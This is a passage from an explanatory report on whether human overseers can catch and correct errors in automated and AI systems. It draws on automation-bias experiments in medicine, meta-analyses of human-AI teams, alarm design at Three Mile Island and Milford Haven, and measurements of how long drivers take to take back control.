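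The students with the computer did worse at monitoring than those without it. Those with the computer missed events when it gave no prompt (omission errors) and followed wrong recommendations that contradicted both their training and the instruments (commission errors). They could have caught every mistake by looking at the instruments, so they didn't fail for lack of information. Trained pilots might have checked the instruments more than these students did.

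Psychologists had usually studied automation bias and complacency separately. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two overlap because both depend on attention. On this account, a student who follows a wrong recommendation may never have checked it against the instruments, or may have looked at them without taking in what they showed. Telling people that the computer can be wrong may not change where they look, even if it changes what they believe about the computer.

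Alberdi (2009) similarly objected that the word "over-reliance" may misdescribe why people make these errors. Organisations that see the problem as over-reliance tend to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address all the causes.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Medical experiments can measure this more precisely, because researchers can choose cases with a known answer and decide which suggestions will be wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for categorising findings in breast images. Each image came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

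The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category. The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America.

| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

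Experience helped a lot when the suggestion was wrong but made almost no difference when it was right. But even the most experienced group, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, judged fewer than half of the wrongly labelled images correctly.

The suggestions were right for 28 of the 40 test images, or 70%. If the percentages in the table apply to those 40 images, the inexperienced radiologists were right about 62% of the time overall, the moderately experienced 64% and the very experienced 71%. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have done better than the first two groups and almost as well as the third.

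The experiment probably makes radiologists look worse than they are at work. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. BI-RADS also has several categories, so a radiologist could realise that a suggestion was wrong and still choose another wrong category. And because every image came with a suggestion, nobody knows how many of the 12 the radiologists would have rated correctly without one.

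*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports a test in which nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, in 20 scans, once with AI and once without. Some of the AI's marks were false. In those cases, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable 63% of the time without the AI but only 23% of the time with it. For moderately experienced readers, the figure fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. This suggests that long experience can keep people from being misled by false marks, but each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

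A system can also mislead people by failing to mark a problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. When the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39%, compared with 71% for the same cases without AI. The study was small and its test set had unusually many errors. But it shows why a hospital should not judge its radiologists only by the false marks they reject. It should give at least as much weight to the cancers they miss with the system but would have found without it.

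### Training and wrong advice in general

The AI Act relies on overseers who are trained and aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and was free to use or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT. Half the doctors received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

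The doctors with the altered recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, a medical news service, about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the average includes doctors who may never have seen the errors.

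These doctors were still susceptible to the bias after taking the course. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. It also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better with no recommendations. Qazi's group has since tested a nudge meant to reduce the bias.

The effect may also have little to do with machines. A doctor who reads a wrong laboratory result or a colleague's mistaken note is more likely to get the diagnosis wrong, but that isn't automation bias. To isolate a bias towards machines, the trial would have needed a group that received the same errors from a human source.

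According to Sánchez, another experiment made roughly that comparison by giving doctors the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. This suggests that the problem is wrong advice in general, which weakens the case for warning overseers about machines in particular. The result is less reassuring for anyone relying on oversight, because the patient still gets the wrong diagnosis. A faulty system can also mislead every doctor who uses it, while a colleague's mistaken note affects one patient.

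### A heart-sound program that failed by degrees

In these experiments the system made scattered mistakes. Schlicker and colleagues instead studied a system that breaks down over time, which is the kind of failure a human overseer is often there to catch.

Researchers recruited 48 people to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI program. Eighteen were final-year medical students, 19 were resident physicians, who practise under supervision, and 11 were experienced doctors, though the paper calls them all physicians. The researchers told the participants that the program had been 96% accurate in validation.

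Each participant heard 40 sounds in four blocks of ten, and half the sounds in each block were abnormal. The researchers edited the program's recommendations so that they were right 90% of the time in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and never in the fourth. In the fourth block, they also paired each sound with an on-screen picture from a different recording, as a further clue that something was badly wrong.

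Half the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the sound. The other half had to classify the sound first and could change their answer after seeing the recommendation, a method called cognitive forcing. Their first answers also served as an unassisted baseline.

Across both groups, participants' accuracy with the program fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Unassisted accuracy did not fall significantly. In the first block, participants using the program did worse than the program itself, which was right 90% of the time. From the second block on, they did better than the program but worse than the unassisted baseline.

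The last block gives the clearest measure of how well participants caught errors. There were only two possible answers and the program always gave the wrong one, so every correct answer was an override. Participants' hit rate was 58%, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. This was still operative oversight by the definition used here, because without the participants all the wrong outputs would have gone through.

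Few participants realised that the program was getting worse. After the experiment, six of the 48 mentioned it without prompting. When asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed reduced reliability. The signs were strong, since a doctor who is right 80% of the time alone, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the program's, would disagree with it on about three of the first ten sounds and eight of the last ten.

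One reason may be that people doubted themselves instead. In the group that answered first, confidence in their initial answers fell although their accuracy did not, and it began to fall earlier than trust in the program. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led participants to question their own judgement. That would have been sensible at the start, because a program that is right 96% of the time will be right in six of every seven disagreements with a doctor who is right 80% of the time. But participants were wrong to keep acting on the 96% figure after the evidence contradicted it.

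The experiment has several limits:

- Participants heard isolated recordings. At work, a doctor can examine the patient, look at other results and ask a colleague.
- The program went from 90% to 0% within 40 cases. A real fault might be subtler and harder to notice, or last longer and give people more time to notice it.
- The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness or practice may have affected the results.
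- The wrong recommendations and the mismatched pictures came together in the last block, so the researchers could not fully separate their effects. The unassisted answers came from the same mismatched recordings, however, and they held up.

A large share of the participants were students, but adjusting for experience did not change the conclusions. Still, with only 11 experienced doctors, the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage for them.

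Schlicker and colleagues conclude that hospitals and developers may be better placed than individual doctors to detect a malfunction, because they can track results across many patients. Sánchez describes a case that supports this conclusion. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. A later check of 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Doctors used the program one patient at a time and could not have learned its overall miss rate from any single case.

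### Why judging first did not help

Schlicker and colleagues expected cognitive forcing, in which people answer before seeing the system's answer, to improve accuracy, but it did not. In the last block, the group that answered first was right 52% of the time and the other group 65%. Cognitive forcing is a popular remedy because a person who has already reached a conclusion seems less likely to adopt someone else's.

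With 24 people in each group, this difference of 12.5 points has a margin of error of about 14 points. It is therefore weak evidence that making people answer first did harm, and it does not suggest that doing so helped. Participants formed their own judgements, as intended, but some then gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. When asked, 33% of those who had to answer first said they had noticed the decline, compared with 42% of the others.

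Other evidence supports having people make their own judgement before they see the system's. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion when they saw it before making up their own minds. The effect was particularly strong when a language model's explanation came first. An earlier experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) also found that cognitive forcing (prompting people to think a decision through themselves) can reduce over-reliance.

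These results need not conflict. Recording a judgement protects people only if they are willing to defend it, and someone who believes that the program is 96% accurate has little reason to. The method may work better if people are told honestly how often the system fails on similar cases. Even where it doesn't improve decisions, it gives the employer a running record of how accurate people are without the system.

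### Outputs that are easy to check

AI assistance has worked well in some large medical trials. The MASAI trial in Sweden, which Sánchez reviews, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by two readers, the standard method. Radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and had 44% less reading to do. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

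In a smaller trial, 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors gained almost nothing from access to a system that was much better at diagnosis than they were, at least on written cases.

Sánchez suggests that the difference lies in how hard the output is to check. Software that marks a spot on a mammogram shows the radiologist where to look, and looking takes seconds. Checking a full diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, so a doctor who could not have found the right answer may also be unable to recognise it. Green similarly argues that judging a prediction is harder than making one, but Sánchez's explanation applies only to outputs that people cannot quickly compare with something they can see. Nobody has tested the explanation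 directly, and the two trials differed in many other ways.

The MASAI trial compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who did not, and no group of women relied on the AI alone. Radiologists with AI met the benchmark set by radiologists without it, but the trial did not test whether they do better than the AI alone, so it does not show that they catch the AI's mistakes.

### When people and machines do better together

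*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much like an overseer who approves each case. Because the experiments measured performance in different ways, the researchers converted the results to Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores.

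Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The second figure combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

Two tasks from a single study show the pattern. The AI was 73% accurate in both:

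| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 errors the AI made on the birds for the combined score to reach 90%. On the hotel reviews, they introduced more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. This fits Bainbridge's point that staff are poorly placed to check a system that does the job better than they do.

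The average loss is less stable than the pattern. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising AI, points out that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found it again in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). However, only 171 of the results included the AI working alone. AI agents also searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage.

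People and automated systems can still do better together than either does alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with advice from a language model did about 10% better than people alone or the model alone, whichever performed better.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the experiments were unfair to people. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that participants typically had one session, about 30 cases and no practice. Only ten of the papers included conditions in which participants learned whether each answer was right. Without that feedback, it is hard to learn when to trust a system.

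Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also explained its output. In studies with explanations, human-AI combinations tended to beat the better of the two alone when there was feedback (g = 0.30, though the uncertainty range includes zero) and did worse when there wasn't (g = −0.31). None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so those that provided it may have differed in other ways.

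This is a good objection to the experiments, but it only partly strengthens the case for oversight at work. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but a clerk who approves an automated refusal of credit never learns whether the applicant would have repaid the loan. People may also misread the results they do see. Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI had wrongly sorted fictitious patients into those highly sensitive to a treatment and those less sensitive. The treatment worked equally well in both groups, but doctors who saw the outcomes judged it more effective for the supposedly sensitive patients. In a second experiment, the treatment did nothing for anyone, and the doctors did not notice that either.

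### The break-even point

Whether a review is worth having depends on how many errors the reviewer fixes and how many sound outputs the reviewer spoils. With p, h and f again standing for prevalence, hit rate and false-alarm rate, let B be the benefit of fixing one error and C the cost of spoiling one sound output. (Earlier calculations used D for this cost and C for the harm from an error that goes through.)

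If the reviewer fixes every error they catch, review helps only if

h × p × B > f × (1 − p) × C

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs and 1% are wrong. A reviewer with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5% fixes 60 of the 100 errors but spoils 495 of the 9,900 sound outputs, so the number of wrong outputs rises from 100 to 535. If fixing an error does as much good as spoiling a sound output does harm (B = C), the review does much more harm than good.

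The reviewer does more good than harm if B is more than 8.25 times C (495 ÷ 60). If B is five times C, the reviewer adds 300C of benefit and 495C of harm, so review still does more harm than good. If B is 20 times C, the benefit rises to 1,200C while the harm stays the same, and the reviewer is well worth having.

Changing the reviewer or the system moves the break-even point:

| Out of 10,000 outputs | Errors fixed | Sound outputs spoiled | B must exceed |
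|---|---|---|---|
| 1% wrong, h = 60%, f = 5% | 60 | 495 | 8.25 × C |
| 1% wrong, h = 100%, f = 5% | 100 | 495 | 4.95 × C |
| 1% wrong, h = 60%, f = 0.5% | 60 | about 50 | 0.83 × C |
| 10% wrong, h = 60%, f = 5% | 600 | 450 | 0.75 × C |

In the second row, even a reviewer who catches every error does more harm than good if B equals C. When a system is rarely wrong, an employer gains more by reducing false alarms than by improving detection, so training that mainly teaches people to be suspicious is poorly suited to it. An employer can also lower C by sending rejected outputs to a second person instead of replacing them at once. A false alarm may then take only a few minutes to resolve.

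The heart-sound experiment gives a rough idea of real rates. In the first block, where nine of ten recommendations were right, participants were 81% accurate. Whatever their hit rate, they must have rejected between about 10% and 21% of the correct recommendations. If they behaved the same way with a program that was wrong 1% of the time, B would have to be at least 20 times C. That could be true if the choice is between missing a serious heart defect and ordering an unnecessary scan. This estimate extrapolates from ten recordings, though, and people might reject fewer recommendations from a program that was nearly always right.

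The evidence mostly supports the view that whether oversight works depends on conditions. People can correct a system when they are better at the task than it is, or when they can quickly check its output against something they can see. The critics are right about the common case in which staff review a system that outperforms them, have only the information it gives them, and work where missing an error is not much worse than raising a false alarm. In the defenders' favor, even the confused participants in the heart-sound experiment stopped more than half of the wrong outputs.

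To find out whether people can tell when the system is wrong, organisations would have to record the system's original output, the overseer's final decision and what later proved correct. They could then calculate the hit rate (h) and the false-alarm rate (f) separately, which they can't do from an overall accuracy figure. With 10,000 real cases and 100 errors, they could estimate h to within about ten percentage points and f to within half a point. In some cases, nobody finds out whether the decision was correct, as when a lender refuses a loan. The lender could approve a random sample of the applications it would otherwise refuse and see who repays.

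They would also have to decide what B and C are before seeing the results. If overseers in most workplaces did better than the break-even point, the defenders would be right that people can spot a system's errors well enough to be useful. If overseers fell short even with feedback and evidence of their own, the critics would be right, and better training or screens would be unlikely to change that.

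## Do dashboards and alarms show what the overseer needs?

Overseers rarely watch the machine itself. A plant operator reads lights and numbers, a nurse listens for an alarm from a monitor in the next room, and a caseworker sees a score. The students in the flight simulator had instruments that were always right, but real instruments can be wrong, and some measure something other than what the overseer needs to know.

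### The light at Three Mile Island

In 1979, a relief valve at Three Mile Island stuck open when it should have closed 13 seconds into the accident. A light on the control panel came on when the valve opened and then went out, so the operators believed the valve had closed. But the light only showed whether the valve's opening mechanism had electric power. Cutting the power was the instruction to close, so the light went out whether or not the valve moved.

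The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of cooling water escaped, more than a third of what the system held. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) lists the lack of a valve position indicator among the root causes and notes that a "command to close" signal is not an adequate proxy for the valve's actual position.

A display can show either what a machine has been instructed to do or what it is doing. The two match as long as everything works, so an overseer can rely on a display of instructions for years without noticing the difference. They differ when the machine fails to carry out an instruction, which is when the overseer most needs to know what it is doing. An AI agent's activity log has the same weakness if it lists a file as deleted only because the agent issued the command.

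A likelihood ratio measures how much an indication should change someone's mind. For the light, it is

P(light off | valve open) ÷ P(light off | valve closed)

Once the power is off, the light is off whether the valve has closed or stuck open. A dark light is equally likely in both cases, so the ratio is 1 and the light doesn't change the odds that the valve is open. A sensor on the valve itself that read "closed" for 99% of closed valves and 2% of open ones would give a ratio of about 0.02, so a "closed" reading would cut those odds about fiftyfold.

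The operators had other evidence. Under one emergency procedure, a temperature of 200°F in the drain pipe below the valve meant the valve was open, and the pipe reached 285°F. But a slight leak had kept the pipe near 200°F for some time before the accident, and the shift supervisor thought the extra heat was left over from when the valve had opened. An alarm also went off for high water in the reactor building's sump. Contrary to Elish's account, two lights showed that the valves on the backup water line were closed, but a maintenance tag covered one and the operator missed the other.

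More than 100 alarms went off within minutes. One operator later told investigators that he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel, because it wasn't giving them any useful information. The signs of an open valve were scattered among all this, while the light seemed to show directly whether the valve was open or closed. Without the light, the operators might have taken the hot pipe more seriously.

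### Mode confusion

Even an accurate display can mislead people if the same number means different things at different times. Many automated systems have several modes, and a person who is mistaken about the current mode will misread what the system is doing. Researchers call this mode confusion.

In January 1992, an Airbus A320 descending towards Strasbourg hit a mountain, killing 87 people. Its pilots could set the descent in either of two modes, using the same control and small display window for both. In one mode, "3.3" meant a slope of 3.3 degrees, or roughly 800 feet per minute at that speed. In the other, "33" meant 3,300 feet per minute, about four times as steep. The aircraft was descending at about 3,300 feet per minute. Investigators could not establish the cause, but they thought it quite possible that the crew had confused the modes.

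In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), Nadine Sarter and David Woods argued that extra modes make a system more flexible but give its users more to know and keep track of. Some cockpit systems also change mode without a new command, for example when the aircraft reaches a chosen altitude. A pilot who correctly remembers the last button they pressed may therefore be wrong about the current mode. The typical mistake is then to miss a change and fail to intervene, rather than to press the wrong button.

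Mode confusion occurs even though the cockpit displays the current mode, usually as a short label. Pilots still have to work out from the label what the automation will do next. A line showing where the current descent leads would make that easier. Pilots' familiarity with these systems has not solved the problem. The PARC/CAST working group found in 2013 that mode confusion errors were still occurring.

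### Milford Haven and the limits on alarms

On 24 July 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, followed about five hours of trouble in the plant. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), reported in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* that a control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, so liquid kept flowing into a vessel that it could not leave. The display was meant to show the valve's state but showed it wrongly, and HSE blamed poor maintenance of the plant and its instruments.

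The control-room screens also gave no overview of the process, so it was hard for operators to compare the flow into the vessel with the flow out. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* describes a barrage of alarms throughout the five hours. In the last 11 minutes, the two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds.

Alarms can arrive faster than operators can handle them. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) describes a study that used video recordings of operators in realistic simulator training to estimate that they needed an average of about 49 seconds per alarm. At that pace, two operators sharing 275 alarms would need nearly two hours.

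In 1999 the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA), an industry body, published limits in a guide to alarm systems. In normal operation, an operator should get fewer than one alarm every ten minutes on average. For the ten minutes after a major upset, the guide gives these ratings:

| Alarms in ten minutes | Rating |
|---|---|
| Under 10 | Should be manageable, but may be difficult if several need a complex response |
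| 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with |
| Over 100 | Definitely excessive, and operators will very likely stop using the system |

EEMUA still maintains the guide, and *Alarm Systems* (2024) is the fourth edition. A comparison by IChemE (2021) shows that the international standard IEC 62682 sets nearly the same limits. In an alarm flood, alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage them. IChemE gives the example of more than ten alarms in ten minutes, and counts the flood as over only when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

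Reising and Montgomery checked 37 operator consoles, mostly in North American refineries and petrochemical plants, against EEMUA's limits on alarm rates. About a third met the limit for normal operation. None stayed below ten alarms in every ten-minute period. Two came close, but they may not have had a serious upset during the study. Twenty-four had at least one period with more than 100 alarms. The companies said the sample overrepresented their better consoles. The data are more than 20 years old, so they show how hard the limits were to meet at the time rather than how plants perform today.

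Limiting the number of alarms is not enough to make them useful. At an Australian gas plant that exploded in 1998, operators routinely ignored 300 to 400 alarms a day, according to HPOG, a group that works on human performance in the oil and gas industry. That is two or three every ten minutes, well short of an alarm flood. HSE's guidance also requires every alarm to have a defined response and to leave operators enough time to carry it out. In 2012, automated emails at the trading firm Knight Capital pointed to a fault, but they had no defined response and staff did not act on them.

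### Why most alarms can be false

An accurate detector can still produce mostly false alarms if faults are rare. Suppose a machine has a fault in 0.1% of its operating hours. A detector sounds in 95% of the hours with a fault and in 1% of the hours without one. Over 100,000 hours:

real alarms = 100 × 0.95 = 95

false alarms = 99,900 × 0.01 = 999

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are real. One detector of this kind would sound about every four days, so an operator watching 500 of them would get between five and six alarms an hour. That rate is just within EEMUA's limit for normal operation, even though more than nine in ten of the alarms would be false.

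Ignoring such alarms can be reasonable. Let L be the harm that a response prevents when the alarm is real, and K the harm that responding causes, such as leaving another task unfinished. Because the probability that an alarm is real is 0.087, responding is worthwhile only if 0.087 × L > K, which means L must be more than about 11.5 times K. An operator should still check for a possible gas leak, but may reasonably leave a slightly warm motor until the next round. However, people who get used to ignoring harmless alarms may ignore serious ones too. If alarms are independent, there is a 40% chance that ten in a row will all be false.

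Raising the threshold at which the detector sounds reduces false alarms but makes it miss more faults. If the detector's readings follow the bell curves used to calculate d′, a threshold strict enough to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% also cuts the hit rate from 95% to about 81%. Another way to reduce false alarms is to sound the alarm only when two detectors agree.

| Over 100,000 hours | Real alarms | False alarms | Missed faults | Share of alarms that are real |
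|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 95 | 999 | 5 | 9% |
| Higher threshold | 81 | 100 | 19 | 45% |
| Two detectors must agree | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90% |

The higher threshold makes the detector miss almost four times as many faults, but it could still improve oversight. If operators respond to half the alarms at the original threshold, they respond to about 48 faults. If they respond to 90% at the higher threshold, they respond to about 73. Requiring two detectors to agree looks better still, but the figures are calculated as if the detectors' errors were unrelated, and two sensors that the same team has neglected may well fail together.

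### Alarms in intensive care

Intensive care monitors can produce hundreds of alarms per patient per day. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites 950 to 987 alarms per patient per day, or about one every 90 seconds. *Determining Factors of Alarm Fatigue among Nurses in Intensive Care Units*, a Polish pilot study, cites 150 to 400 per patient per shift. It adds that responding to alarms takes up 35% of a nurse's working time, although only 5% to 13% of alarms lead to a clinical response.

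Estimates of the share of alarms that are false vary widely. TheAAA counts of 950 to 987 came with a share of 15.3%, while *Degree of Alarm Fatigue and Mental Workload of Hospital Nurses* cites 72% to 99%. The two estimates probably measure different things. An alarm can correctly report that a patient's oxygen has dropped and still require no action, because the level recovers within seconds. Under the international standard for medical alarms, an alarm is actionable only if staff are expected to intervene within a certain time to prevent or counteract a decline. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* reports that fewer than 23% of intensive-care alarms are actionable by that definition. For a nurse deciding whether to leave another patient, the share of alarms that are actionable matters more than the share that are accurate.

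The result is usually called alarm fatigue, meaning that staff become desensitised and respond late, wrongly or not at all. The word "fatigue" suggests exhaustion, but nurses may also have learned, correctly, that most alarms need no action. If exhaustion were the whole explanation, nurses who worked more would probably report more alarm fatigue. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* surveyed 70 nurses at a German university hospital and found that those who worked more than eight days a month did not report significantly more alarm fatigue than those who worked fewer. A survey this small could have missed a real difference, and it relied on nurses' own reports rather than observing how they responded to alarms.

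### Alarm systems that people have improved

Defenders of oversight can reply that these are equipment faults, which can be fixed. *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events* gives some of the clearest figures. Sixteen nurses cared for patients in a simulated hospital unit, with and without a smartwatch that made it easier to check what each alarm was about.

| | Without the watch | With the watch |
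|---|---|---|
| Median response to actionable alarms | 8.1 minutes | 3.3 minutes |
| Slowest response to an actionable alarm | 63 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Median response to other alarms | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 minutes |

The nurses achieved this without significantly reducing their time with patients. Even with the watch, they responded more slowly to important alarms than to the others, and some important alarms went unanswered for nearly half an hour. Nurses in an experiment may also try harder with a new device than they would after a year of using it. Because the patients were simulated, the experiment cannot show that fewer real patients would come to harm.

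Cheaper changes, such as training, may also help. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, a review, describes a study in which training nurses to manage alarms, including setting limits for each patient, reduced both alarm fatigue and false alarms. The review also cites evidence that nurses often keep the default settings, so a hospital that only lets them adjust the limits may see little change.

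Industry has a similar record. Reising and Montgomery found an average of 2.3 alarms every ten minutes, compared with about five in an earlier HSE survey, although their sample favoured the better consoles. No single practice explained which consoles did well, and they recommend continuous measurement and correction. To handle upsets, they think plants need alarms that adapt to what the plant is doing. A low-flow alarm, for example, is useless once someone has deliberately stopped the pump.

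### Screens for overseeing AI

Research on screens for AI oversight is at an earlier stage. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) examines what overseers want. In four workshops, groups of three people with backgrounds in computer science or psychology checked an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each, and worked from printed answers, the points awarded and a sample solution.

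Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of answers the system graded badly, or to concentrate on borderline cases. They also wanted to know what their role was, understand how the system reached its grades, contribute something meaningful and talk to other overseers. They then designed screens on paper that might help.

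Faas and colleagues turned these wishes into 12 design considerations, drawing on research into what makes jobs motivating. The considerations are useful because a bored overseer is unlikely to stay attentive, but the workshops did not test whether the proposed screens would help people catch more wrong grades. Trials that measure this for an AI oversight dashboard are hard to find.

More information does not reliably help. Mismatched pictures did not alert most participants in the heart-sound experiment, and in the studies that Berger and colleagues re-examined, explanations were associated with better results only where people also received feedback. Gaube and colleagues say that explanations, measures of uncertainty and figures on the relevant risks "may be prerequisites" for effective oversight, but even if they are, they may not be enough.

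One reason may be that an explanation or confidence score usually comes from the system under review. If a loan program shows 95% confidence as often when it is wrong as when it is right, the likelihood ratio is 1, as it was for the light at Three Mile Island. The clerk would learn more from the applicant's original payslip, or from how often similar decisions had turned out to be wrong. A screen could show both, but the employer would first have to collect the outcomes of past decisions.

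The evidence supports the view that oversight depends on conditions, several of which an inspector can check directly here. As critics argue, an overseer can't rely on a display that shows only the instructions sent, or on alarms that arrive faster than anyone can answer them. Better design can speed up responses considerably, as defenders say, but the evidence that it reduces harm is weaker.

To test whether a particular display supports control, researchers could put its usual overseers in a simulator and introduce faults, including some in which the machine does not carry out an instruction. One group would use the real display, and the other would use an identical-looking one that always showed normal readings. The researchers would record hit rates, false-alarm rates and whether each correct response came in time. They could also pause the simulator and ask the overseers what the machine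 was doing and what it would do next. To reliably detect a rise in the hit rate from 60% to 80%, they would need about 80 independent fault trials in each group. If the two groups prevented equal harm, the display would reassure its users without helping them prevent harm. If that happened with most displays, even carefully redesigned ones, the critics would be right about displays in general.

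## Can people take over or stop a system in time?

An overseer who notices a fault and understands it can still act too late, like the factory worker whose robot arm swung faster than anyone could press the stop button. To see whether there is enough time, someone can add up the delays between the start of the fault and the end of the danger. An overseer prevents the harm only if

noticing + understanding + choosing + acting + the system's own response < time until the harm

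The time on the right is the time available to the overseer, counted from the moment the fault becomes visible, so a late alarm uses up part of it. The last delay on the left is easy to forget. Even if a driver brakes instantly, the car still takes time to stop.

The average response time is a poor guide to how often people will respond within the time budget. Suppose overseers take 2.7 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2 seconds, and a few take much longer than the rest, as is usual for reaction times. If their times follow a log-normal distribution, a common model for such data, about 5% of responses take more than five seconds and 0.7% take more than seven. A five-second budget is almost twice the average, yet overseers would still respond too late in about one emergency in 20. The share of responses made in time is part of s in the earlier arithmetic, the share of catches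 that become successful interventions.

### How long drivers take

Researchers have measured takeover times most thoroughly in driving. The driver of a partially automated car (Level 2 on the industry's scale) must watch the road throughout, while the driver of a conditionally automated car (Level 3) may do something else until the car signals them to take over.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It defined takeover time as the time from a request or a critical event until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

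Comparisons within the same studies show what made a difference:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| The driver was holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| The driver's eyes were closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds slower |
| The driver had a long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 seconds slower |
| The request used sound instead of only a visual signal | 1.41 seconds faster |
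| The driver was taking over for the second time | 1.00 second faster |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound each rest on five or fewer studies. Drivers with more time probably took longer because they used it to check the mirrors or adjust their seats, so a slow takeover can be a careful one. Because practice helps, the experiments may overstate how well people take over on real roads. Most tested the same people repeatedly, whereas a real driver may go months before facing a first emergency.

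The average also leaves out the worst cases, because drivers who never responded have no takeover time to include. Zhang and colleagues note that accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their results cannot establish how much time is safe. Almost all the studies used simulators, where nobody can get hurt.

Drivers can also take the controls quickly and still drive badly. In some experiments, drivers with little time responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds after taking over to steer steadily again. A car company that measured only the first movement of the wheel would therefore miss most of the recovery.

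Newer work has looked more at how well drivers take over. In 2022, Bradley Weaver and Patricia DeLucia pooled 51 experiments and found that drivers took over less well if they had been doing another task, particularly one that needed the same abilities as driving. They found only weak evidence that having less time made takeovers worse, and no benefit from extra information the car gave drivers during the handover. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time*, a meta-analysis of 42 papers, sorts such tasks by whether they occupy the eyes, ears, hands or mind. Texting occupies at least the eyes and hands, which a driver needs immediately to take over.

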